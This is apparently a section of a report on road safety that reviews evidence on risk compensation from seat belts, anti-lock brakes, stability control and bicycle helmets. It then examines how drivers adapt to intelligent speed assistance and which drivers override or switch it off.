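For ISA, this suggests that some errors damage trust much more than others. A driver who passes an exit ramp signed at 60 km/h and sees 60 appear on the dashboard can tell what went wrong. A reading of 5 mph on an open road has no visible cause and may lead the driver to doubt the system everywhere. Manufacturers could remove many of the inexplicable errors by filtering out impossible limits, as Thatcham recommends. They could also show whether a limit came from a sign or the map, so a driver in a newly signed 30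 km/h zone would understand why the car still showed 50.

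## Do people take more risks when they are made safer?

Some people take more risks when a device makes them safer, but in most road-safety studies this cancels only part of the device's benefit, and often too little to measure. Taking more risk because you feel safer is called risk compensation, and it is a form of behavioural adaptation. Even a little risk compensation could cancel the small benefit of an ISA chime. Most of the evidence comes from seat belts, anti-lock brakes, stability control and bicycle helmets, and researchers have argued about it for fifty years.

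### Three versions of the claim

In 1975, the American economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of the argument that people take more risks when they are made safer. In his model, drivers weigh safety against other things they want, such as getting home sooner. If driving faster saves a driver time worth €2 on a trip but adds €3 to the expected cost of injury, the driver stays at the slower speed. A seat belt that halves the cost of injury reduces the €3 to €1.50, which makes driving faster worthwhile. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so the faster driving increases their risk. Keeler (1993) points out in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* that total deaths could even rise on this theory.

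Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a stronger claim in 1982, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose from risky and cautious behaviour. When they feel safer than the target, they take more risk until they are back at it, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. If so, the long-run accident rate depends on the target, not on how safe the cars and roads are. Better brakes would not lower the rate, but a cash bonus for driving without a crash might, because it rewards caution and so could lower the target.

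The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the most modest version of this idea in a 1990 report by a group of road-safety experts. They concluded that drivers often respond to a safety measure in ways its designers did not intend, and that this usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. The OECD's concept of behavioural adaptation also covers changes in behaviour by people who feel no safer.

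### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of the expected benefit that fails to appear:

offset = 1 − observed benefit / expected benefit

If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 10% and deaths fall by 6%, the offset is 40%. If deaths stay the same, it is 100%, and if they rise by 2%, it is 120%.

| Version | Predicted offset |
|---|---|
| Peltzman | Any size, including more than 100%. His own estimate was about 100%. |
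| Wilde | 100% in the long run, unless the measure changes the target level of risk |
| OECD | Usually between 0 and 100% |

An offset can be positive even if nobody took more risks. The expected benefit may have been too high, because engineers often base it on tests in which expert drivers use the device perfectly. Some owners may not use the device, or may use it wrongly. In the invented region from the previous section, ISA would prevent 170 injuries a year if nobody adapted and 120 once drivers paid less attention, an offset of 29%. If drivers then kept ISA on for only half their driving, it would prevent 60 injuries and the offset would rise to 65%, with no further drop in attention.

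Estimates of the offset are also subject to chance. If the observed fall of 6% has a confidence interval of 1 to 11%, the offset could be anything from 90% to slightly below zero. Thomas Traynor made the general point in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) that a gap between engineers' and economists' estimates is only indirect evidence of riskier driving. Better tests measure risky driving directly, or measure whether deaths rise among people the device does not protect.

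### Peltzman's data

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to deaths in the years before the rules and used it to predict how many people would have died afterwards without the rules. The actual number of deaths was close to the prediction. He wrote that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

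Peltzman's national figures suggested that fewer people died inside cars and more died outside them, as his theory would predict, but his comparison of states did not show this pattern. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the longer version of the study, he described the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Critics attacked Peltzman's model within two years. Hans Joksch rebuilt its equations in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* and found them unstable, a serious fault in a model meant to predict. He also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death totals, while other researchers had found that belts and safer car designs substantially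 reduced occupant deaths.

Robertson then tried a more direct method in *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981). He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, when cars built before and after the rules shared the same roads. After allowing for the vehicles' type and age, he estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those years. The regulated cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists per mile, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts that they would kill more. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985), Garbacz re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign of an offset.

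Robertson's comparison is more convincing than Peltzman's, though people who buy newer cars may also drive differently. With national totals, a slight change in the assumed trend can shift the estimate by thousands of deaths, and many other things changed on American roads between 1965 and 1972.

### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) does this with data on belt use and deaths from every state between 1983 and 1997. People may be more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts look harmful in a direct comparison of belt use and deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore used the laws to isolate changes in belt use that were unrelated to local danger.

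If belted drivers are less careful, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this. They did find that mandatory belt laws cut deaths among people in cars by 4 to 6%. Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced that result in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added 22 years of data and used a newer statistical method. They linked primary belt laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to a 5 to 9% fall in occupant deaths.

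Cohen and Einav's estimate of the lives saved by belts was still well below the one used by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By the formula, this gap is an offset, but the direct test found no compensation to explain it. One likely reason is that the drivers who crash most are the last to buckle up. A law that raises belt use from 40% to 70% would then mainly affect drivers who seldom crash.

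The pedestrian test could miss a small effect, because many things besides belts affect pedestrian deaths. However, in a Dutch experiment that Wiel Janssen published in 1994, people who did not normally wear a belt drove faster after they started wearing one. Some people probably do take more risks when they wear a belt, but across the United States the extra risk was too small to show up in deaths outside the car.

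### Anti-lock brakes

The best evidence for risk compensation comes from anti-lock brakes. They stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer, and on most surfaces the car stops sooner. One prediction, based on German crash data, was that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers in Munich tested Wilde's theory on a taxi fleet. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. Wilde reports the results in his book *Target Risk*. Over three years and 747 crashes, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes the taxi had,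 found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less well and got into more near-conflicts with other traffic.

This is strong evidence, because the researchers saw both the riskier driving and the lack of a safety benefit. But taxi drivers are unusual. They drive all day, so they learn what their brakes can do, and a faster trip leaves time for another fare.

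*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) compared ordinary American drivers' crashes between 1995 and 2007 in similar vehicles with and without anti-lock brakes. The table shows the results for passenger cars.

| Crashes | Change with anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% (not significant) |
| Fatal, car ran off the road | +9% |
| Fatal, car ran off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% |
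| Fatal, with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% |
| All crashes, including those without injuries | −6% |

Compared with the German prediction, a 1% fall in fatal crashes means that at least 90% of the expected benefit was offset. The comparison is loose because the prediction covered severe crashes in another country, but anti-lock brakes clearly saved far fewer lives than engineers had hoped.

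Faster driving could explain the pattern, because good brakes help a driver stop behind a queue but do little for one who enters a bend too fast. To test this, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, used a laser to measure the speeds of passing cars at sites in Ohio and identified those with anti-lock brakes from their number plates. Cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at every site, but the difference was never statistically significant. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers do not adapt to anti-lock brakes in real driving. Their data don't support so broad a conclusion, because the speed differences were all in the same direction and a roadside laser can't detect drivers who follow more closely or brake later.

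Kahane and Dang could not explain the extra run-off-road crashes, but they thought part of the cause was that drivers did not know how to use anti-lock brakes. Many had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which stops an anti-lock system from working properly. In the early 1990s, cars with anti-lock brakes had 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes than cars without them. After public campaigns told drivers to keep pressing the brake pedal, the excess was only 9%. It was about as large in new designs as in old ones, so better equipment does not explain the improvement. The trend does not fit Wilde's theory well, because drivers should have compensated more as they got to know their brakes. Kahane and Dang also suggested a physical cause. Hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, and a driver who then steers, as anti-lock brakes allow, can send the car into a slide.

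### Stability control

Electronic stability control corrects that kind of slide by braking individual wheels and adjusting engine power. It uses much of the same equipment as anti-lock brakes, but the results are very different. In a statistical analysis, NHTSA found that stability control reduced a car's chance of being in a fatal crash by 23% and its chance of a fatal rollover by 56%. If drivers held firmly to a target level of risk, they should have cancelled this benefit as well.

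af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, combined 57 samples of crash data and are more sceptical. Their pooled estimates were still large, with 60% fewer run-off-road crashes, 70% fewer rollovers and 18% fewer crashes of all the kinds studied. But the results varied much more between studies than chance would explain, and none of the studies recorded how long people had been driving with the system, so drivers might adapt later.

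They also point out a weakness in the usual method that could hide risk compensation. Researchers rarely know how far each car has driven, so they compare the crashes that stability control should prevent with crashes that it should not affect, usually rear-end ones. Suppose that cars without the system have 100 run-off-road crashes for every 100 rear-end crashes, and cars with it have 60 for every 100. The study would report a 40% reduction. If drivers with the system also became careless and had 20% more rear-end crashes, the ratio would be 60 to 120 and the study would report a 50% reduction, so riskier driving would make the system look more effective.

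A few studies avoid this problem by counting crashes per vehicle or per kilometre. In Australia and New Zealand, Keall and Newstead found 64% fewer rollovers per registered vehicle with stability control and 9% fewer crashes overall. Careful people may have bought the safer cars first, which would exaggerate the benefit. However, af Wåhlberg and Dorn found larger effects in studies that compared the same models with and without the system than in studies that compared all cars. If careful buyers explained most of the benefit, the studies of all cars should have found the larger effects. Stability control probably saves somewhat fewer lives than the early studies suggested, but only a very large hidden offset could cancel reductions of this size.

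### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists ride less carefully when they wear helmets, as opponents of helmet laws often argue. Eighteen studies did not support the argument, three gave mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, people with helmets behaved more safely than people without them, for example by drinking less before riding or breaking fewer traffic rules.

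The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the studies compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and cautious people are more likely to wear one. If a cyclist always stops at red lights and always wears a helmet, we can't tell from that whether the helmet changed how she rides.

Only three studies, all in Norway, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In two of them, regular helmet users rode more slowly without one, while other cyclists rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues rightly do not count these studies as support for risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet does not show that putting one on makes people speed up. But the result does suggest that regular users adjust their speed to how safe they feel. In the third study, cyclists who did not routinely wear helmets rode no slower after taking one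 off, even if they had been given time to get used to it. A helmet law mainly affects people who do not already wear one, and the experiments found no change in speed for them.

Both supportive studies came from one British laboratory. In the first, Ian Walker found that drivers left him less room when overtaking if he wore a helmet, but a later analysis found no effect on whether they passed within a metre. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports the second. The researchers told participants that they were testing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. The game posed no physical danger, so it is hard to know what the result means for traffic.

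In a French study of 1,798 cyclists, men with helmets rode faster than men without them (19.2 km/h versus 16.8), but only in areas where cyclists were slow on average, and women showed no difference. The cyclists chose whether to wear a helmet, so faster riders may have been more inclined to wear one. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) criticise other researchers for citing this kind of evidence too readily.

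Recent reviews of risk compensation have been about COVID-19, and a search found no meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 that covered roads. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence that face coverings made people more or less likely to follow other precautions. One experiment, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, found that people came closer to a partner in a mask, but the compensation was at most partial. A meta-analysis by Sorrentino, Fiorilla and colleagues (2025) found that about 70% of people perceived a risk from the disease whether or not they had been vaccinated. This is weak evidence against the idea that protection makes people feel safe, and it doesn't show whether vaccination changed their behaviour.

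### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund, an American injury-prevention researcher, tried to explain why people compensate for some safety measures and not others. He proposed that people compensate only if they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it. Bjoernskau similarly argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers need both a motive and a way to act on it.

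The table applies Hedlund's conditions to the cases above. The entries are rough judgements and are not Hedlund's own.

| Measure | Noticed? | Affects the person? | Motive? | Freedom? | Riskier behaviour found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-lock brakes, private cars | Often not | Seldom | Weak | Yes | Not clearly |
| Stability control | Seldom | Seldom | Weak | Yes | Not directly tested |
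| Seat belts | Yes | Slightly | Weak | Yes | In one experiment, but not in deaths outside the car |
| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Slightly | Varies | Yes | Slight, among regular users |

The conditions explain the difference between taxis and private cars well. In a national telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, many American drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did or whether their own car had them. People can't deliberately use up a safety margin they don't know about. By contrast, on a closed track, drivers who had heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised with them drove faster and braked later than drivers in ordinary cars who had been told nothing.

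Hedlund's conditions are less helpful with belts and helmets. People notice both and are free to ride or drive faster, so the lack of a clear effect must come from a weak motive or from how little the measure changes the journey. Nobody has measured either of these independently, so it is easy to decide afterwards that the motive was weak. The balloon experiment, if its result holds up, is a counterexample, because its participants took more risks without thinking of the helmet as protection. Hedlund's list is most useful for identifying which devices need testing. A driver who sees ISA working on every trip and is in a hurry meets all four conditions, unless the system holds the car at the limit.

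### Wilde's and Adams's replies

Wilde's best reply to his critics was that risk homeostasis is about deaths per person over the long run, whereas most studies count crashes per kilometre. If safer cars encourage people to drive further, or at night and in snow, deaths per kilometre can fall while just as many people die. He pointed out that American traffic deaths per mile fell by about 90% between the early 1920s and the late 1980s, while deaths per person were roughly the same at the end of that period as at the start.

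Later figures count against Wilde's theory. American road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1972 to about 11 in 2019, although people drove much more. Wilde could answer that Americans had become less willing to accept risk, so their target level of risk had fallen. But unless someone can measure that target separately from the death rate, this answer would fit any result, and the theory would predict nothing.

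Wilde had better evidence that incentives matter. In the fourth year of the Munich study, the taxi company began charging drivers for part of the repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records, and crashes fell sharply. Wilde also reports in the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, that companies which pay workers bonuses for avoiding accidents usually save more than twice what the bonuses cost. This evidence supports his view that people respond to what they stand to gain or lose, but it does not show that engineering fails, and a company could use incentives and engineering together.

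John Adams, a British geographer, argued that critics paid too little attention to people outside the car. After Britain made front seat belts compulsory in 1983, more pedestrians, cyclists and rear-seat passengers died than expected from the earlier trend, while deaths among drivers fell. Adams attributed much of that fall to a crackdown on drink-driving in the same year. Peltzman's theory predicts this pattern, which is the strongest evidence from seat belts for risk compensation. But the evidence comes from one law in one country, and Cohen and Einav did not find this pattern when they compared dozens of laws passed at different times.

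Adams also questioned whether falling deaths always mean safer roads. With Mayer Hillman and John Whitelegg, he found that 80% of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, but only 9% did in 1990. Fewer children died on the roads partly because parents no longer let them near traffic. His critics have no good answer to this, since casualty counts leave out what people give up to stay safe. This is a reason to measure how much people walk and cycle as well, but it doesn't show that drivers cancel the benefit of seat belts.

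The OECD's version of the claim fits the evidence best. Drivers can completely offset the benefit of a safety measure, as the Munich taxis show, but stability control and seat-belt laws reduced deaths by too much for this to be the norm. Some people may still adapt, especially when they know what a device can do and gain something by taking more risk.

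## How do drivers adapt to speed assistance, and who switches it off?

Drivers who had ISA for several months mostly drove better in other ways too. They gave way to pedestrians more often and kept slightly farther behind the car in front. Researchers have also found some riskier driving, mainly in simulators and short trials. Disuse looks like the bigger problem, because the drivers who speed most are the most likely to override ISA or turn it off.

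### What changed in the trials

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial in the Swedish city of Lund from 1999 to 2002, in which researchers fitted 284 cars with an accelerator pedal that pushed back at the speed limit. Drivers could go faster by pressing three to five times as hard as usual, but they could not turn the system off inside the city. Two observers rode with some of the drivers before they had the pedal and again after long use (Hjälmdahl, 2004, *In-vehicle speed adaptation*). *Speed regulation by in-car active accelerator pedal*, a paper on the same observations, covers 28 drivers who had used the pedal for at least six months.

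| Behaviour | Without ISA | After long use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed to give way to pedestrians at crossings | 46% of 118 encounters | 32% of 115 |
| Made errors in giving way to other vehicles | 12% of 94 encounters | 4% of 94 |
| Average time gap to the car in front, on 50 km/h main roads | 1.72 seconds | 1.89 seconds |

The change in behaviour towards pedestrians matters most for safety. It is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point fall is about 1 to 26 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the encounters involved the same 28 people. The improvement towards other vehicles could be due to chance. The longer time gap is significant but small, about 2.4 metres at 50 km/h. Hjälmdahl attributes the better behaviour to lower speeds, which give drivers more time to notice other people and make them more willing to stop. Speed humps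 have had a similar effect.

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports a British trial in which 79 drivers were each given a car for six months. ISA was off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last. Drivers could override it by pressing a button or pushing the accelerator all the way down. During the four months with ISA, drivers said they paid more attention to pedestrians and other road users, and observers on test drives recorded less bad driving.

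The drivers also reported fewer errors, lapses and violations over time, and the reported numbers kept falling after ISA was removed. But data from the cars show that speeding was no lower overall in the last month than in the first, so people's accounts of their driving can apparently improve when their driving has not. Researchers in Lund also found that drivers' impressions of how much their speed and following distance had changed did not match the measurements.

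Streetsblog New York City reported that New York's first 50 cars with ISA had 36% fewer hard-braking incidents. ISA may not explain the difference, because the city gave no figure for comparable cars without the device, and the roads the cars were driven on may have changed.

Earlier studies were less favourable. In a 1993 Swedish trial included in Hjälmdahl's review, drivers with ISA turned corners faster and followed more closely, although observers estimated the distances by eye. A later European project measured following distances and found longer time gaps on urban roads but shorter ones on rural roads. In a 1997 simulator study by Oliver Carsten and Samantha Comte, drivers with a speed limiter pulled out into smaller gaps in traffic. Carsten found that drivers also accepted smaller gaps in a larger British project, and their near-collisions were closer, although they got into fewer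 conflicts overall.

The Lund researchers checked the cars' speed data for faster turning at junctions and found none. None of the earlier trials had lasted more than about two months, so some of the riskier behaviour in those trials may have come from drivers still getting used to the system. Lund's drivers could also override their system, whereas some of the earlier systems were strict limiters.

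The difference between a limiter and an overridable system matters most for overtaking. A driver who needs to gain 50 metres on a lorry doing 80 km/h takes 6 seconds and about 180 metres of road at 110 km/h, but 18 seconds and 450 metres if ISA holds the car at 90 km/h. Jamson, Chorlton and colleagues (2007), in *Results of Simulator Experiments*, tested 32 drivers on a simulated rural road with short overtaking lanes and a limiter they could not override. With the limiter on, drivers tried to overtake less often, especially where the lane was short, which is a benefit. But they abandoned more of their attempts, cut back in more sharply, and spent more time in the hatched area where the lane ran out.

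EU rules let drivers press through the accelerator's resistance, so they can finish overtaking quickly. But a driver who has never pressed through it may still hesitate while on the wrong side of the road. Even drivers in the British field trial, who could override ISA and had months of practice, felt less safe overtaking with it.

### Making up lost time

A driver who feels held back may try to recover the time elsewhere, by taking a bend faster or pulling out into a smaller gap. Drivers in the British field trial felt more time pressure as the trial went on, which gives some support for this motive. Yet they lose very little time. Driving 10 km at a steady 50 km/h instead of 55 takes 65 seconds longer, and in a city the faster driver would spend much of that time waiting at red lights. Across all driving in Lund, travel time fell by 0.6%, probably because drivers with ISA drove more smoothly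 and spent less time waiting at lights. By the end of the British trial, drivers were less likely to believe that speeding would make their journey shorter.

If drivers were making up time, they should have driven faster outside Lund, where the pedal was inactive unless they turned it on. Hjälmdahl compared speeds there and found no change. In *The effects of active accelerator pedal in cars*, Draskóczy, Varhelyi and colleagues (2002) concluded that the trial showed practically no negative compensation.

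Hjälmdahl's figures contain one possible exception. On central streets with a 30 km/h limit, drivers who had supported ISA from the start slowed from 24.6 to 23.4 km/h, while those who had opposed it sped up from 24.8 to 26.3. Drivers who said the pedal had made driving less enjoyable sped up by a similar amount. These speeds are below the limit, so the pedal would not have pushed back, and the pattern is what one would expect if drivers were making up time. However, this is only one of many comparisons in the study, and an extra 1.5 km/h at that speed adds little danger compared with the danger avoided when the same opponents slowed by 5 km/h on 70 km/h roads.

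### Treating the limit as a target

Some drivers normally stay a little below the limit to be safe. A pedal that signals exactly where the limit is lets them drive right up to it. Hjälmdahl found signs of this on Lund's 50 km/h main roads, where the slowest drivers sped up slightly, though by much less than the fastest drivers slowed down. In the British trial, ISA left the distribution of speeds below the limit largely unchanged, apart from a cluster just under it.

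This is more dangerous where the limit is too fast for the conditions. In a simulator study Comte published in 1999, drivers with a limiter set to the ordinary speed limit drove faster in fog and bad weather than drivers with no limiter. They may have taken the limit as a sign of what was safe, or left the choice of speed to the system. Either way, ISA could add risk even when it has the legal limit right, and an accuracy test would not detect this.

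### Relying on the system to notice signs

After long use, drivers in Lund sometimes forgot to change their speed when the limit rose or fell outside the city. This happened too rarely to show up in the speeds the cars recorded, but Hjälmdahl thought the difference from the drivers' earlier behaviour was clear enough to conclude that some had handed part of the task to the system.

Relying on the system instead of watching for signs is the adaptation most likely to matter in Europe today. Drivers in Lund relied on the pedal inside a mapped area and forgot to watch for signs when they left it. A driver whose car misses a tenth or a quarter of limit changes has no such boundary to remind them. In the British trial, speeding returned to roughly its old level in the month after ISA was removed, so four months with the system do not seem to have lastingly weakened drivers' habit of watching for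 signs. But a few missed signs at roadworks could easily go unnoticed in a month's total speeding figures.

ISA may also free up drivers' attention. Drivers in Lund said they looked at the speedometer less, and Várhelyi, Hydén and colleagues, in *The effects of Large Scale use of active accelerator pedal*, reported increased attention among them. Monitoring could have the opposite effect. Fleet drivers interviewed by Tate and colleagues worried that a system that sends speed data to an employer would make them watch their speed more and the road less.

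Some people use the freed attention for something other than driving. Almost half of young drivers use driver aids to do other things, according to a German survey reported in ntv's *48 Prozent der jungen Autofahrer nutzen Assistenzsysteme für andere Dinge* (2026). That figure covers driver aids in general, including those that steer or keep a distance. These give drivers much more opportunity to do other things than ISA does, since drivers with ISA still have to steer and keep their distance themselves.

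### Irritation

Jamson and colleagues note that studies of speed limiters have often found that drivers feel more frustrated. In a Dutch trial of 20 cars with a limiter in Tilburg, both the drivers and people in ordinary cars around them became annoyed. Satisfaction in the British trial dipped after the first month but then rose, so early complaints may exaggerate how much people will dislike ISA later. But by the end, the same drivers were more likely to agree that speeding would make them feel good.

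There is little evidence that irritated drivers become aggressive. They are more likely to override the system or get rid of it.

### How often drivers override ISA

*Would those who need ISA, use it?* (Jamson, 2006) measured how much people use ISA when they can turn it off. Eight people drove a 70 km route in a car that limited them to the legal speed, with buttons on the steering wheel to turn ISA on and off. They kept it on about 60% of the time. In a rural zone with a 48 km/h (30 mph) limit, just after a much faster road, they used it only 30% of the time, and some said that traffic behind had pressured them to go faster. On a second drive about a week later, almost everyone used it around 10% less.

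Drivers who turned ISA off were not always speeding. They had the system off for 40% of the time but exceeded the limit for only about 10%. For the rest they were below it, often in traffic where ISA would have made no difference. Jamson's system also prompted drivers to accept or reject each new limit, so some may have left it off because they didn't bother to press a button.

Overrides also became more frequent over time in Lund. Speeds fell sharply when the pedal was first activated, then rose gradually over the following months, mostly because drivers who opposed the system had started pressing through the resistance. Sixteen drivers kept the pedal for an extra year, and their speeds were higher after 18 to 23 months than after 6 to 11, though still lower than without it.

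In New York, overrides instead became rarer after the early weeks, but those drivers worked for an employer that tracked the vehicles. Drivers in private cars are much more like the drivers in Lund, so a trial of a few weeks would probably overstate how well ISA works for them.

### The people who need it most

Lai and colleagues found that men, younger drivers and people who had said they intended to speed overrode ISA more than others. They concluded that the drivers who need ISA most tend to use it least. Those who intended to speed differed from the rest on 70 mph roads, where overriding was most common, but not on 30 mph roads.

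Jamson reached the same conclusion from her eight drivers on the road. The faster drivers tended to use ISA less (a correlation of −0.43). She reports this as statistically significant, but the study is weak evidence by itself, because a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with eight people, and her ten simulator drivers showed no such relationship.

The evidence from Lund is better. On 70 km/h main roads, the drivers who abandoned the trial had averaged 78.7 km/h before the pedal was activated, compared with 73.9 km/h for those who completed it. Those who wanted to keep the pedal afterwards had averaged 72.4 km/h. *Will ISA be effective?* (Hjälmdahl and Varhelyi, 2004) concluded that the pedal works well on drivers who speed by accident but less well on those who speed deliberately.

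However, opponents who stayed in the trial slowed by about 5 km/h on those roads, as much as supporters did. They still drove faster at the end because they had started out faster. A pedal that pushes back can therefore slow drivers who dislike it, provided they keep it. More of the benefit is lost when drivers get rid of it. In Lund that meant leaving the trial, but in a new European car it can take just one button press.

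The Lund trial probably understates this loss because its drivers were volunteers. The researchers wrote to 3,863 car owners, and 625 were interested. Of the 278 participants whose initial attitude they recorded, 71% favoured the system and 15% opposed it. In Umeå, another Swedish city, people who declined to join a similar trial reported more speeding than those who joined.

Even if fast drivers use ISA some of the time, its benefit shrinks a lot. Suppose speeding causes 100 injuries a year in a region, and ISA prevents half of them wherever it is on.

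| | Careful drivers | Fast drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Injuries from speeding, without ISA | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Share of their driving with ISA on | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Injuries prevented | 16 | 6 | 22 |

If both groups used ISA for 68% of their driving, it would prevent 34 injuries. Because the fast drivers mostly turn it off, it prevents 22, about a third fewer. Persuading the careful drivers to leave it on all the time would raise overall use by 16 percentage points and prevent four more injuries. If the fast drivers used it for 40% of their driving instead of 20%, overall use would rise by 4 points, but it would prevent six more injuries.

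The overall share of driving with ISA on, which manufacturers must report to the European Commission, can therefore be a misleading measure of ISA's benefit. It would be much more useful if manufacturers also reported it separately for drivers who often speed when ISA is off.

In the trials, law-abiding drivers turned ISA off less than drivers who tended to speed, even though a larger share of their warnings are false. This may be because the trials' maps were accurate enough that careful drivers seldom got warnings. In cars whose systems make more errors, both groups may switch ISA off.

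### Deactivation in today's cars

No public figures based on vehicle data show how often European drivers turn ISA off. Recent surveys rely on self-reports and mostly cover driver aids in general.

The largest survey, conducted in Australia by the insurer IAG and its partners, covered 2,024 drivers of cars with driver aids (Hines, 2026, *New IAG study*). It reported that 60% turn the systems off, while 57% use them regularly. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 17% of drivers do both, so the 60% must include people who switch off one aid or do so only occasionally. The survey therefore doesn't show that 60% of drivers have ISA off.

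In a British survey of 1,350 motorists, commissioned by a car dealer, the figures for particular aids were lower. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports that 21% disable automatic emergency braking and nearly 18% avoid lane-keeping assistance. Drivers rarely notice emergency braking until it activates, so the 21% figure is surprisingly high, and some respondents may have been thinking of a different aid. The reported results do not include ISA.

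In Germany, AUTO BILD's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reported in November 2026 that only 35% of drivers were very satisfied with their driver aids and that false alarms made drivers less willing to accept them. Dissatisfied drivers may still leave an aid on, so these findings don't show how many switch it off either.

### Do errors make people switch it off?

Some direct evidence supports Thatcham's claim that wrong readings lead drivers to switch ISA off. Several people whom Tate and colleagues interviewed in New Zealand found their systems unreliable, so they trusted them less. Some turned ISA off, or stopped using it on the parts of a drive where it gave wrong alerts. The interviews show that errors cause drivers to stop using ISA, but not how often this happens. The German survey's results are consistent with this, but they don't separate ISA from other aids.

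Errors are not the only reason drivers switch ISA off. In Jamson's study, the car's computer stored the limits for a fixed route, so wrong readings should have been rare, yet drivers still had ISA off 40% of the time. Lund's fastest drivers stopped using a system whose map was made specifically for one city. Greater accuracy would probably lead more of the drivers who want to obey the limit to leave ISA on, but it would have little effect on those who don't.

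The manufacturers' data could show how much errors matter. If drivers switched ISA off much more often in the MG ZS than in the BMW i5, and both cars gave the same kind of warning, Thatcham would have a strong case. The Commission would need figures for each model and would have to allow for differences between their buyers.

### Designs that keep ISA in use

An accelerator pedal that pushes back when the driver speeds makes no noise and is harder to ignore than a chime. In Sweden's national trials, it reduced speeds somewhat more than a beep and flashing light did, but the comparison was between drivers in different cities. In *ISA in the USA?*, an IIHS survey, American drivers were 21% more likely to say they would keep this kind of pedal turned on than a speed limiter. This supports choosing the pedal over a limiter, but it doesn't show that drivers would keep the pedal on longer than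 a chime. Members of the Swedish public said they were more interested in getting a beep than a pedal.

With a mute button, a commuter who gets the same false warning every morning could silence only that warning and keep ISA on for the rest of the trip. There seems to be no published trial of whether drivers use the button this way or just to speed without hearing warnings. Manufacturers could investigate by recording whether drivers who have the button turn ISA off less often.

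ISA turns back on each time the car starts, so someone who makes three trips a day would have to turn it off about 1,100 times a year to avoid it completely. Many people will forget or not bother, especially on short trips. Jamson's system was also on at the start of each drive, and drivers still turned it off for much of the time, but she did not compare it with a system that stayed off. Reactivation very likely increases use, but we don't know by how much. It could also annoy people into looking for a way to disable the system permanently.

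Most Americans in the IIHS survey accepted ISA that acted at 10 mph over the limit, but only between a quarter and a third accepted it at 1 to 2 mph over. FenderBender's *Drivers would welcome anti speeding tech, survey shows* adds that a threshold as strict as the EU's might lead more American drivers to disable ISA.

A large tolerance would remove most of the safety benefit. On the Norwegian road discussed earlier, a tolerance of 10 km/h would shrink the reduction in deaths from about 18% to 2%. Even if the tolerance doubled use from 30% to 60%, the overall reduction would fall from 5.4% to 1.2%. A tolerance of 2 or 3 km/h might be worth testing, because it would remove warnings about slight speeding while still slowing most people who speed.

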